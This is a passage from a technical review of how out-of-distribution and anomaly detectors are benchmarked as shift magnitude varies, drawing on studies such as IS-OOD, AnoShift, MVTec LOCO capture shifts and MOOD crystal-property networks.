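- GradNorm, which compares the classifier's output with a uniform distribution and measures the size of the resulting gradient

They report that AUROC rises by nearly 40% from the lowest to the highest semantic level for most detectors, with GradNorm and RankFeat as the exceptions. The fitted slopes indicate that this means percentage points. For softmax confidence, the slope is 5.59 points per level, or about 39 points over seven steps. (One point is 0.01 of AUROC.)

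| Detector | Slope, points per semantic level | Rise from level 1 to 8 on the fitted line | AUROC, all of ImageNet-21K | AUROC, larger semantic shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 6.64 | 0.46 | 0.654 | 0.787 |
| Softmax confidence | 5.59 | 0.39 | 0.680 | 0.795 |
| ASH | 5.56 | 0.39 | 0.723 | 0.837 |
| ODIN | 5.26 | 0.37 | 0.741 | 0.849 |
| DICE | 4.52 | 0.32 | 0.694 | 0.789 |
| Mahalanobis | 3.50 | 0.25 | 0.523 | 0.589 |
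| GradNorm | 1.27 | 0.09 | 0.701 | 0.730 |
| RankFeat | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.573 | 0.590 |

Among the five detectors with the steepest slopes, the gap between the best and worst AUROC shrinks from 0.087 on all of ImageNet-21K to 0.062 on the larger shifts. Among all eight detectors, the gap grows from 0.218 to 0.260 because the AUROCs of Mahalanobis and RankFeat remain below 0.6. The full collection includes the larger shifts, so comparing the smaller shifts directly with the larger ones would probably show bigger changes.

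The ranking changes too. GradNorm leads the nearest-neighbour detector by 0.047 on the full collection but trails it by 0.057 on the larger shifts. A benchmark made up mostly of images close to ImageNet-1K would favour GradNorm.

Long and colleagues suggest that GradNorm and RankFeat may respond to low-level features that CLIP doesn't capture. If so, a detector with a flat curve may still be sensitive to shift, and its AUROC might rise steeply on a scale that measured those features.

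### Why a steep slope is not the same as a good detector

The slopes in the table are what Long and colleagues call sensitivity. If xᵢ is the AUROC at level i, x̄ is the mean over the levels and n is the number of levels, then:

sensitivity = |Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(i − (n + 1)/2)| / Σ(i − (n + 1)/2)²

This is the absolute slope of the best-fit line for AUROC against level. Long and colleagues consider a detector better if it has high semantic sensitivity and low covariate sensitivity.

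A detector with an AUROC of 1 at every level has a semantic sensitivity of zero, the worst possible value. Less extreme cases also go wrong, as these invented detectors show:

| Detector | AUROC at levels 1 to 8 | Sensitivity, points per level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 throughout | 0 |
| B | 0.60, 0.80, 0.95, then 0.99 throughout | 4.5 |
| C | Rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.85 | 5.0 |
| D | Falls steadily from 0.85 to 0.50 | 5.0 |

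B outperforms C at every level but has a lower sensitivity, because its curve reaches the ceiling early and then flattens. D has the same sensitivity as C because the formula does not account for the sign of the slope. Long and colleagues also report the correlation between AUROC and level, which distinguishes C from D but not good detectors from bad ones. The correlation is undefined for A because its AUROC never varies.

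The problem also affects the results of Long and colleagues. They name the nearest-neighbour detector as the best by semantic sensitivity, but five of the other seven detectors have a higher AUROC on the full collection. On a second dataset, which contains generated images, the sensitivity of softmax confidence drops from 5.59 to 2.33. They explain that most detectors do better at low semantic levels on that dataset, and this improvement lowers their sensitivity.

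Sensitivity is still useful for finding detectors whose performance barely depends on content, as long as it is reported alongside AUROC. Sensitivity rankings also depend on the metric. When Long and colleagues use FPR@95 instead of AUROC, ASH has the steepest semantic slope, at 7.75 points per level, and the nearest-neighbour detector falls to third.

### Changes of style can help or hinder

On ImageNet-21K, detection gets slightly harder as the covariate level rises, except with RankFeat. But the dataset contains few drastic style changes, so Long and colleagues generated 320,000 images with a version of Stable Diffusion XL. They combined ImageNet-21K labels with 51 styles, including watercolour, pixel art and paper cut-outs, and made 5,000 images for each of the 64 subsets.

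| Detector | Covariate slope, ImageNet-21K (points per level) | Covariate slope, generated images (points per level) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | −2.18 | +1.71 |
| Mahalanobis | −1.98 | +2.91 |
| Softmax confidence | −1.95 | +0.23 |
| ASH | −1.73 | +0.75 |
| DICE | −1.29 | −0.13 |
| GradNorm | −0.56 | −0.72 |
| ODIN | −0.46 | +0.72 |
| RankFeat | +0.83 | −1.03 |

Five detectors change from a negative slope to a positive one. Long and colleagues propose that a mild style change makes the content harder to recognise, and so hides that it is new, while a drastic change is unusual enough to raise the anomaly score by itself. If so, a detector that benefits from the paper cut-out style would probably also flag a paper cut-out of a familiar dog, which is a false alarm when the aim is to find new content.

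On ImageNet-21K, 88% of the images at covariate level 8 are also at semantic level 8, where detection is easiest for all eight detectors. This overlap and the omission of small subsets should make high covariate levels look easier than they are, so the uneven grid doesn't explain the negative slopes. The true effect of a mild style change may be even more negative.

The two datasets use different scales. Long and colleagues graded the generated images by the distance between the text of each prompt and the ImageNet-1K images, so level 5 may not mean the same thing in both datasets. Generated images also have visual patterns that photographs lack, which may help detectors at every level, but GradNorm performed much worse on generated images. Long and colleagues suggest that a generated image is likely to show a single object, which makes the classifier's output less uniform, so GradNorm scores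 the image as less anomalous.

### Near, mid and far datasets

Another approach is to grade whole datasets, which is cruder but makes it possible to use established benchmarks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured four distances between each OOD dataset and the ID data in CLIP's feature space. Two compare the distributions as wholes, including the Fréchet distance. The other two are averages over individual images, of the distance to the nearest ID class centre and the distance to the nearest ID class name. A clustering algorithm then sorted the datasets into near, mid and far groups. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, two of the distances and the resulting groups are as follows:

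| OOD dataset | Fréchet distance | Distance to nearest class centre | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.81 | Near |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.93 | Near |
| iSUN (scenes) | 0.49 | 0.84 | Mid |
| LSUN, cropped (scenes) | 0.51 | 0.82 | Mid |
| LSUN, resized (scenes) | 0.52 | 0.86 | Mid |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.70 | 0.86 | Mid |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.64 | 1.15 | Far |
| Textures | 0.67 | 1.06 | Far |

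The order of the datasets depends on the distance measure. SVHN is the furthest dataset by Fréchet distance, but its images lie closer to the class centres than those of Tiny ImageNet, a near dataset. The three groups therefore summarise several kinds of distance rather than positions on a single scale.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network without pretraining, and on a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. They ranked the scores by AUGRC and a related measure. To compute AUGRC, they accept inputs in order from most to least confident and plot the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong against the share accepted. AUGRC is the area under this curve, so lower is better.

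Their OOD tests leave out ID images that the classifier gets wrong, so only OOD inputs count as errors. If a share π of the inputs is OOD, AUGRC equals π²/2 + π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC). With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, an AUROC of 0.9 gives an AUGRC of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.8 gives 0.175. On a single dataset, AUGRC therefore ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC computed without the misclassified ID images.

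The next table lists the scores that most often rank among the best in each group, where "best" includes any score that statistical tests can't distinguish from the top-ranked one.

| Group | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, maximum logit | No consistent leader |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

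CTM is the largest cosine similarity between an input's features and the classifier's weights for any class. The fDBD score averages the distances from the features to the decision boundaries between the predicted class and the others, then divides by the features' distance to the mean of the training data. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the input's similarity to nearby training examples, giving more weight to those the classifier is confident about.

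The length of the feature vector may explain why the leading detectors change on VGG-13. Longer features tend to produce larger logits, which the energy and maximum-logit detectors score as more in-distribution, while the cosine in CTM ignores length. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier argue that OOD features are about as long as ID features when the shift is small, but can be unusually long when it is large.

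This explanation is incomplete. The NNGuide score also grows with feature length, which they identify as its main weakness, yet it is among the best scores on far datasets. They describe their account of the mechanism as exploratory. Which scores perform best also depends on how the network was trained. With one of the three training methods, the Mahalanobis and residual scores join the best group on far data.

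The transformer results differ partly because the features are structured differently. On VGG-13, the class centres point in almost the same directions as the classifier's weights, with an overall cosine similarity of about 0.94 to 0.98 depending on the ID dataset. CTM works well there because ID features closely match the weights of their class. On the transformers, the similarity is only about 0.37 to 0.57.

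The leading scores on the transformers instead measure how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the directions in which training features usually vary. The residual score represents those directions with a flat surface, and kernel PCA reconstruction error uses a curved one. ViM combines the residual with the energy score, while pNML estimates how much the prediction could change if the last layer were retrained with the new input under each possible label.

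### What a two-way split hides

OpenOOD divides datasets into near and far, which would put the mid datasets in the far group. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that eight scores tied for best in this combined group when CIFAR-100 was the ID data and the classifier was a transformer. When they separated mid from far, kernel PCA reconstruction error did best on the mid datasets, and the residual and ViM scores did best on the far ones.

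Averaging ranks across distances can hide differences between detectors. Suppose one detector ranks first on every mid dataset and fifth on every far dataset, a second does the reverse, and a third always ranks third. With equal numbers of mid and far datasets, all three have an average rank of 3. They look equivalent, although the first is the best of the three on mid datasets and the worst on far ones.

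A drawback of the narrower groups is that each contains few datasets. The far group consists only of Places365 and Textures for CIFAR-100, and only of SVHN for Tiny ImageNet, where a leading score may just be good at detecting house numbers. The tests also compare many pairs of scores without correcting for the number of comparisons. With a correction, every score in the reported best groups would stay there, but others might join them, so the evidence that a score belongs in a best group is stronger than the evidence that other scores don't.

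An operator usually doesn't know whether a shift will be near, mid or far. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore trained a model to recommend a shortlist of detection scores from the geometry of a classifier's features alone. They trained it on VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18 networks. They measured its regret, which is how much worse the best score on the shortlist performs than the best of all 22.

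| Choice of score | Regret, near | Regret, mid | Regret, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always CTM | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Recommended shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The recommended shortlist reduces regret by 55% to 80% compared with always using CTM, the best single score in this test. But the shortlist contains about eight scores, and the regret calculation uses whichever turns out best, while an operator would still have to choose among them. A random shortlist, evaluated the same way, achieves much of the reduction. On fine-tuned transformers and 47 ImageNet models, random shortlists did about as well as the recommended ones.

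### Training method and choice of ID data

The differences between VGG-13 and the transformers raise the question of how much distance matters compared with the classifier itself. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. They used eight OOD datasets in four categories:

- near: SSB-Hard and NINCO, two sets of objects from new classes
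- far: iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O
- extreme: handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing
- synthetic: artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures

The OOD category accounts for 34% of the variance in AUROC, the largest share. The interaction between training method and detector accounts for 21%, so changing the training method helps some detectors and harms others. The interaction of all three factors accounts for 9%, and 11% is unexplained.

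The interaction between detector and OOD category is the part most relevant to changes in ranking. It accounts for at most 25%, because that remainder also includes the separate effects of detector and training method and the interaction between training method and category. The shares also depend on which datasets are tested. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near category, the interaction between training method and detector rose from 21% to 33%.

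How well a detector works can depend on how the model was trained, and some detectors are more sensitive to this than others. SCALE, which reshapes the network's activations, has the best average rank across the 56 models, at 5.15, but it works better on the standard ResNet-50 than with several newer training methods. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, has a worse average rank, at 6.54, but its performance varies less between models. Its AUROC is on average only 1.7 points lower on the other models than on the standard one. SCALE is therefore a natural choice for a standard model, but GRAM is safer for one trained in an unusual way.

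Krumpl and colleagues also show that studies can rank detectors differently depending on whether they include misclassified ID images. Softmax confidence separates OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified ones with 0.677. The nearest-neighbour detector's AUROCs are 0.891 and 0.840, respectively. It has the higher AUROC over all ID images, but softmax confidence ranks first if the misclassified images are left out, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do.

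Changing the ID data can reverse rankings too. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven zero-shot detectors on 17 ID datasets. These detectors use a model such as CLIP to compare an image with the names of the ID classes, and need no training for the task. Each had an FPR@95 above 80% on at least one dataset. In a smaller comparison, switching to another vision-language model changed the best detector in 7 of 13 cases.

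They attribute the reversals to two signals, level and sharpness. Level is an image's similarity to the best-matching class name, and sharpness is the level minus the image's average similarity to all the class names. For example, one image might have similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.19 to three class names, and another 0.25, 0.15 and 0.14. The first has the higher level, but both have a sharpness of 0.07.

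MCM, which is softmax confidence applied to these similarities, gives both images the same score. The maximum-logit detector gives them different scores because it uses only the level. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, level separates ID from OOD images well, and FPR@95 is 2% for maximum logit and 23% for MCM. On ImageNet-1K, sharpness is more useful because a typical ID photograph matches one of the thousand class names much better than the rest, while a distant OOD image does not.

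Some detectors add words that don't describe any ID class and check whether the image matches them better than the ID class names. NegLabel, which takes these words from the WordNet dictionary, improves on MCM's FPR@95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but is 38.4 points worse on MNIST. It selects almost the same words for both datasets, and De la Jara and colleagues conclude that WordNet covers the likely alternatives to ImageNet classes better than the alternatives to handwritten digits.

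The proposed remedy converts the detector's own score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among ID images, then uses the lowest of the three. An image therefore looks anomalous if any one signal is unusually low. This reduces the average FPR@95 of MCM from 42.6% to 30.5%. However, the study has no common scale of distance. Changing the ID data also changes how far away the OOD images are, so differences in distance could partly explain the reversals.

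### Whether the spread narrows with distance

Krumpl and colleagues found that the range from lowest to highest AUROC across detectors and models is smaller for near-OOD data than for the extreme and synthetic categories. The ceiling effect would produce the opposite pattern.

This is consistent with the earlier theory, in which overlap limits every detector at small shifts, while at large shifts some detectors approach the ceiling and others fail. The range also depends heavily on the worst detector, so it can grow even as the good detectors converge, as in the results of Long and colleagues.

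In OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K results, quoted earlier, the gap between two of the most common detectors is no smaller on far-OOD data than on near-OOD data. Softmax confidence leads the nearest-neighbour detector by 0.049 AUROC on near-OOD data and trails it by 0.050 on far-OOD data. The worse detector's error, measured as 1 − AUROC, is 1.2 times the better one's on near-OOD data and 1.5 times on far-OOD data.

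### Is CLIP a fair judge of distance?

A distance measured in one network's feature space may favour detectors that use similar features. Long and colleagues call CLIP a "referee", assuming that its training data were broad enough to cover every image in the benchmark. Their detectors use ResNet-50 features, so they don't directly reproduce CLIP's distances. However, the nearest-neighbour detector has the steepest semantic slope on ImageNet-21K, and Long and colleagues also grade the images by nearest-neighbour distance. ASH has a steeper slope on the generated images, which suggests that this similarity doesn't fully explain the nearest-neighbour detector's result.

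For zero-shot detectors, the overlap would be much more serious. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use the distance to the nearest class name, which is one minus the similarity that De la Jara and colleagues call level. If the same CLIP model graded the images and supplied the detector's score, a maximum-logit detector would do better on "distant" images almost by definition. Neither study does this, but a future benchmark easily could.

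Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier checked their groups in several ways. Three versions of CLIP ranked the datasets similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.83 for three of the four distances. The distance to class names was unstable, so they never used it alone. The correlation stayed at 0.85 or higher when they left out any one distance, and a second clustering method produced identical groups in all 12 configurations they tried.

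These checks make it unlikely that the groups depend on one arbitrary choice within the method. But all three encoders are versions of CLIP and may share weaknesses, so a stronger test would use a network trained differently. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that CLIP may be less reliable for fine distinctions, such as between variants of an aircraft, and for industrial defects, such as a scratch on a known part. The number of groups also varies between datasets, and on ImageNet the same procedure selects two rather than three.

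The groups also differ in the type of shift, as in OpenOOD. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the far datasets consist of scenes and textures, so a detector that leads on them may be good at recognising textures rather than at detecting large shifts. IS-OOD reduces this problem by measuring content and style separately, but the boundary between them depends partly on how they are defined. Long and colleagues count "beach" and "snow" as content because they are ImageNet-21K labels, whereas other benchmarks might treat them as background.

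### OOD images that contain familiar objects

Some images in OOD datasets show objects from the ID classes. Images that are indistinguishable from ID data lower the highest AUROC a detector can reach, as unchanged patient records may have done in the hospital benchmark. If such images make up 20% of an OOD dataset, a true AUROC gap of 0.10 between two detectors shrinks to 0.08. Mислabeled images can therefore make a dataset look nearer to the ID data than it is and make differences between detectors look smaller.

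The effect can be worse than this calculation suggests. Long and colleagues found that a classifier gave high confidence to examples of such images, which could give them lower anomaly scores than ordinary ID images. A detector then scores worse because it correctly recognises the familiar object.

Images in NINCO, one of the near datasets that Krumpl and colleagues use, were inspected by hand to remove those containing ID objects. ImageNet-OOD was also built to exclude such images. According to Long and colleagues, the NINCO paper reports that detectors perform better after the removal. Long and colleagues present their own results as further evidence, since the AUROC of softmax confidence rises from 0.680 on all of ImageNet-21K to 0.795 on images with larger semantic shifts, which have fewer labelling problems. But larger shifts should be easier to detect even when every label is correct,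 so this comparison can't separate the effect of shift size from the effect of labelling problems.

De la Jara and colleagues found an image in Places, a common source of far-OOD data for ImageNet, that duplicates one in ImageNet. They also set a similarity threshold that 95% of ImageNet images pass and found that between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images from the traditional OOD datasets pass it too. They caution that these percentages don't estimate how many OOD images contain ID objects, since an image can closely resemble ImageNet on one measure of similarity and still show a new kind of object.

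Long and colleagues argue that manual inspection is laborious and depends on the inspectors' judgement. Grading by distance avoids judging each image individually, but it doesn't remove familiar objects from the collection. It tends to place them at the lowest semantic levels, where a low AUROC may reflect wrong labels as much as weak detectors.

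## Data in which a larger shift does not make detection easier

Detection can get harder as a shift grows, even if a detector's score rises steadily with distance from the training data. This can happen when the normal data shift along with the anomalies, so both look unusual, or when the detector uses features that barely change under the shift. Either can lower the AUROC to chance or below, even without the growing confidence of ReLU networks described earlier.

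### When normal data drift

In most of the experiments so far, the ID data stayed fixed while the OOD data shifted. In many monitoring systems, the detector instead learns from normal data collected at one time or place, then has to separate normal from anomalous inputs collected at another. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Cao, Zhu and Pang, 2023) distinguishes this task from OOD detection because the detector should accept shifted normal data instead of flagging it. The AUROC for this task compares anomalies with normal inputs from the same test set.

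Suppose normal and anomalous scores both have a standard deviation of 1, and an operator sets the threshold at 1.645, which flags 5% of normal inputs in the training period.

| Situation | Mean normal score | Mean anomaly score | AUROC | Normal inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training period | 0 | 2 | 0.921 | 5% |
| Normal data drift | 1.5 | 2 | 0.638 | 44% |
| Normal data drift further | 3 | 2 | 0.240 | 91% |
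| Both drift equally | 3 | 5 | 0.921 | 91% |

In the third row, a typical normal input lies further from the training data than a typical anomaly, so the order of the scores reverses. The same detector would have an AUROC of 0.983 at separating the drifted normal data from the original normal data, so its sensitivity to distance would help with that task even though it harms anomaly detection. In the last row, the threshold no longer works, but the AUROC does not reflect this because it depends only on the ranking, which is preserved.

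Cao and colleagues give a similar explanation for images. A detector trained on normal images in one style may give other normal images high anomaly scores because their background or style differs from that of the training images. Some anomalies get low scores because they share a background or style with the training images.

### Ten years of network traffic

*AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) measured how natural drift affects detectors, using records of network traffic at Kyoto University from 2006 to 2015. Most of the records come from honeypots, machines set up to attract attackers, and nearly all honeypot traffic counts as anomalous. The normal traffic comes from a separate mail and domain-name server. The study trained detectors on normal traffic from 2006–2010 and tested them on other records from those years, on a near period (2011–2013) and on a far period (2014–2015).

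| Detector | Training years | Near period | Far period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.927 | 0.870 | 0.345 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.350 |
| Isolation forest | 0.861 | 0.753 | 0.272 |
| COPOD | 0.856 | 0.542 | 0.504 |
| ECOD | 0.848 | 0.449 | 0.492 |
| BERT | 0.845 | 0.861 | 0.282 |
| Autoencoder | 0.810 | 0.441 | 0.200 |

Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal data close to a single point and scores each record by its distance from that point. COPOD and ECOD give high scores to records with values in the tails of the training distribution. The BERT model hides some features of a record and gives a high score if it assigns their true values a low probability.

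Ten of the eleven detectors in the full comparison score below 0.5 on the far period, although three of those ten are within 0.01 of it. The ranking also changes, as Deep SVDD scores 0.07 higher than COPOD in the training years and 0.33 higher in the near period, but 0.16 lower in the far period.

Both normal and anomalous traffic changed over time. Dragoi and colleagues measured distances between years using all the features together. In the far period, normal traffic was distant from the normal traffic of the training years, while anomalies were close to it. They suggest that one cause was domain-name traffic, which rose from 4% of the total in 2013 to 37% in 2014.

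On the full dataset, the BERT model's AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.91 in each year from 2011 to 2013, then dropped sharply to 0.24 in 2014 and was 0.39 in 2015. Since 2015 is further from the training years than 2014 but has a higher AUROC, elapsed time is a poor measure of shift magnitude here.

The size of the drop also depends on how the traffic is encoded. The main experiment uses binned connection times and byte counts. When Dragoi and colleagues gave five of the detectors the original numbers instead, all five did better on the far period. ECOD rose from 0.49 to 0.61 and COPOD from 0.50 to 0.60, both above chance. The autoencoder improved from 0.44 to 0.87 on the near period but reached only 0.31 on the far one.

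Training on labelled examples of both normal and anomalous traffic didn't prevent the failure. XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, was trained this way, and its AUROC fell from 0.998 in the training years to 0.986 in the near period and 0.387 in the far period.

### Changes of lighting and framing

In the traffic data, normal and anomalous records changed in different ways. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) applied the same changes to normal and anomalous images. It used MVTec LOCO, a set of product photographs in which the anomalies are missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. The test images were darkened or shrunk within the frame, neither of which changes whether a product is correct. The wrong parts are therefore a semantic shift, and the changes in lighting and framing are a covariate shift.

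In the mixed test, each image randomly receives one of the six alterations or none, and a single AUROC covers the whole set. The other columns give the AUROC when all images share one condition.

| Detector | Unaltered | 20% darker | 40% darker | 60% darker | 5% smaller | 10% smaller | 15% smaller | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.820 | 0.744 | 0.747 | 0.648 | 0.619 | 0.681 |
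| SALAD | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.780 | 0.808 | 0.947 | 0.873 | 0.834 | 0.623 |
| LogSAD | 0.892 | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.800 | 0.757 | 0.676 | 0.705 | 0.739 |
| PatchCore | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.743 | 0.727 | 0.672 | 0.628 | 0.573 | 0.657 |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.934 | 0.938 | 0.928 | 0.924 | 0.910 | 0.925 |

The first four detectors score an image at least partly by its distance from normal training images. Their AUROC falls by 9.7 to 34.1 points in the mixed test, and LogSAD moves from third to first among them. The ranking also depends on the type of change. CSAD does better than SALAD on images darkened by 20% or 40%, but SALAD leads by at least 20 points at every reduction in size. This comparison favours SALAD somewhat, because one of its inputs came from the unaltered images.

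SALAD's mixed AUROC is lower than its AUROC under any single condition. The earlier table of Gaussian scores shows how this can happen. If half the test images follow the table's first row and half follow its last, the AUROC is 0.921 within each half but only about 0.77 overall, because many drifted normal images score higher than undrifted anomalies.

Efe and Temizel use this difference to divide each detector's loss into two parts. SALAD loses 34.1 points, 23.3 of them from comparing scores across conditions. An operator who monitored the lighting could recover some of that loss by setting a separate threshold for each condition. Separate thresholds would help CSAD much less, because it loses 22.7 of its 29.6 points within single conditions.

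Efe and Temizel's own classifier learns to separate normal images from synthetic anomalies that an image editor makes from those same images. It loses only 0.7 points, even though it wasn't trained on changes in brightness or size. This may be because its normal and anomalous training images share the same conditions, so a change in lighting affects both alike. They didn't isolate this effect, and training on blurred and noisy images may also have helped. Both alterations are simulated, and real low light would add sensor noise and uneven illumination.

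### When only the anomalies move

Detection performance can also fall as shift magnitude grows because of how a study defines the magnitude. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (Baweja, 2026) simulated interference with satellite-navigation receivers, including jamming, false signals (spoofing) and reflected signals, and tested thirteen detectors on four classes of impairment. The normal data come from the same distribution throughout, and a scale s multiplies the strength of every impairment. At s = 1 the impairments match those used for training, and the shift magnitude is 1 − s. A larger shift therefore means a weaker impairment, closer to the normal data.

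Baweja measured how far each detector's AUROC fell below its value at s = 1. The average loss was 0.002 at s = 0.8, 0.010 at 0.6, 0.019 at 0.4 and 0.064 at 0.2. Across the 52 pairs of detector and impairment, the rank correlation between shift (1 − s) and loss averaged 0.50, and it was positive in 42 pairs. The exceptions were detectors already close to chance at s = 1, so their AUROC had little room to fall. As Baweja acknowledges, weaker impairments are unsurprisingly harder to detect. The same results would show the usual rise in performance with distance from the normal data if they were plotted against impairment strength instead of 1 − s.

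Learned detectors that combined all five of the receiver's measurements lost 0.013 on average, compared with 0.033 for learned detectors that used only one. A learned detector and a simple physical rule lost the same amount when both used the same single measurement, so in this simulation the number of measurements mattered more than whether the detector was trained.

Detectors failed differently on real recordings. In the SatGrid dataset, a spoofer transmits false GPS signals at several power levels, and the genuine signals serve as normal data. In one recording session, four detectors had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.67 at the lowest power, and all of them fell below 0.5 as the power rose. The false signals had shifted past the normal data and now looked healthier than the genuine ones, so the detectors missed them much as the earlier test, which flags only high values, misses a downward shift.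 A detector that also flagged unusually healthy signals might have caught them.

### When the features do not register the shift

The second cause arises when the normal data stay fixed and the OOD data clearly differ from them, but the difference hardly appears in the numbers the detector receives. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested this on graph neural networks that represent a crystal as a network of atoms and predict one of its physical properties.

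Each split divides a dataset by a chemical or structural rule, such as whether a material contains oxygen or has a cubic crystal structure. The larger group is ID and the smaller one is OOD. Five prediction tasks, four network architectures and 15 rules give 300 combinations, of which 264 had enough OOD materials to use. The detectors use embeddings, which are the features from the layer just before the network's output.

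None of the 15 detectors did much better than chance. The best was the cosine detector, which uses the similarity between an input's embedding and the most similar training embedding. Its AUROC averaged 0.531 and exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of the settings. Every detector's median AUROC was within 0.01 of 0.5.

### Signal that detectors miss and signal that is absent

Either the detectors miss a difference between the ID and OOD embeddings, or there is no difference. To determine which was the case, Yu and colleagues used supervised probes, which are small classifiers trained on embeddings labelled as ID or OOD. They trained each probe on four-fifths of the embeddings, measured its AUROC on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test set. An operator can't use a probe as a detector because it needs examples of the OOD data in advance, but its AUROC indicates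 how much signal the embeddings contain.

| Property that the network predicts | Linear probe | Mean of 15 detectors | Cosine detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| Formation energy (perovskites) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| Phonon frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 |

A task counts as "method-bottlenecked" if the probe's AUROC is at least 0.55 and exceeds the detectors' mean by at least 0.05. Refractive index and shear modulus meet this condition, which suggests that better detectors could help. The other three tasks are "encoder-bottlenecked" because the probe's AUROC is below 0.55. A better detector would have little information to use, so improving detection would require changing the network.

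The first label depends on what the probe is compared with. The probe's lead shrinks to 0.03 for refractive index and 0.04 for shear modulus when it is compared with the cosine detector instead of the mean, which moves both tasks into a third category, "mixed". The mean exaggerates how much signal a sensible choice of detector would miss, because it includes detectors that few operators would choose, such as a one-class support vector machine with an AUROC of 0.496. However, comparing the probe with the best detector is also problematic, because identifying that detector also requires labelled OOD data. The encoder label doesn't change, because it depends only on the probe.

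Averages over a task also hide large differences between splits. For shear modulus, the probe beat chance at the 1% significance level in 16 of 60 settings, with an AUROC close to 1 in some. Most of the other settings showed no clear signal, even though the task as a whole is labelled method-bottlenecked.

A probe that performs at chance shows only that this kind of classifier couldn't extract the information, not that the information is missing. But a small neural network did no better than the linear probe. Yu and colleagues also found that the probes stayed near chance on the encoder-bottlenecked tasks even when the ID and OOD materials differed substantially in chemical composition. The shift was present in the inputs but had largely disappeared from the embeddings.

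The property the network is trained to predict probably explains much of this. The shear-modulus and bulk-modulus datasets are the same size and use the same 15 rules and four architectures, yet the probe reaches 0.600 for shear modulus and 0.494 for bulk modulus. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict bulk modulus from coarse quantities such as density and average bond stiffness, without preserving the details that distinguish the two groups.

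### Prediction error as a measure of magnitude

Yu and colleagues then measured each shift by its harm, using the ratio of the network's mean absolute error on OOD materials to its error on ID materials. They fitted this line for each detector:

AUROC = α + β log₁₀(OOD error / ID error)

The slope β is the rise in AUROC for each tenfold increase in the ratio. R² is the share of the variation in AUROC that the line explains. The line was fitted to all 264 settings and again to the 153 in which the OOD error was larger.

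| Detector | β, all settings | R², all settings | β, larger OOD error | R², larger OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.322 | 0.27 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| Mahalanobis, with several clusters | 0.228 | 0.23 | 0.309 | 0.21 |
| ViM, residual only | 0.184 | 0.19 | 0.230 | 0.15 |
| Isolation forest | 0.160 | 0.21 | 0.185 | 0.15 |
| Linear probe | 0.321 | 0.13 | 0.745 | 0.38 |

Across the 153 settings, doubling the error ratio is associated with a rise of about 0.18 in the cosine detector's AUROC (0.598 × log₁₀ 2) and about 0.06 in the isolation forest's. The difference between the two therefore tends to grow with the size of the shift, whereas a ceiling effect would shrink it. Both detectors are still far from an AUROC of 1 in most settings.

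One of the larger shifts separates materials with halogens such as chlorine from the rest. For refractive index, one architecture's error rose from 0.49 to 1.56, a ratio of 3.2. The fitted line predicts that the cosine detector's AUROC is about 0.30 higher at this ratio than at a ratio of 1. Such large ratios are uncommon, and the detector's mean AUROC across the 153 settings was only 0.549.

In the other 111 settings, the network was at least as accurate on the OOD materials as on the ID ones. For bulk modulus, average errors on the two groups were almost equal in all four architectures. As with the off-peak traffic in the first section, flagging the OOD materials in such a split would not have identified worse predictions. Phonon frequency is more worrying, because average errors rose by about 10% to 14% while the probes detected almost nothing.

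The regression is a limited guide to other data. The settings overlap, and two of the 15 rules, "cubic" and "high symmetry", have the same definition. Calculating the error ratio also requires the true properties of the OOD materials, so the ratio can explain a detector's performance afterwards but can't predict it before deployment.

### What a benchmark has to state

A benchmark should state whether the normal data, the anomalies or both move as the shift magnitude increases. If both can move, it should report how far the normal test data and the test anomalies each lie from the normal training data. Readers could then see a reversal like the one in the traffic data, which a label such as "far" hides.

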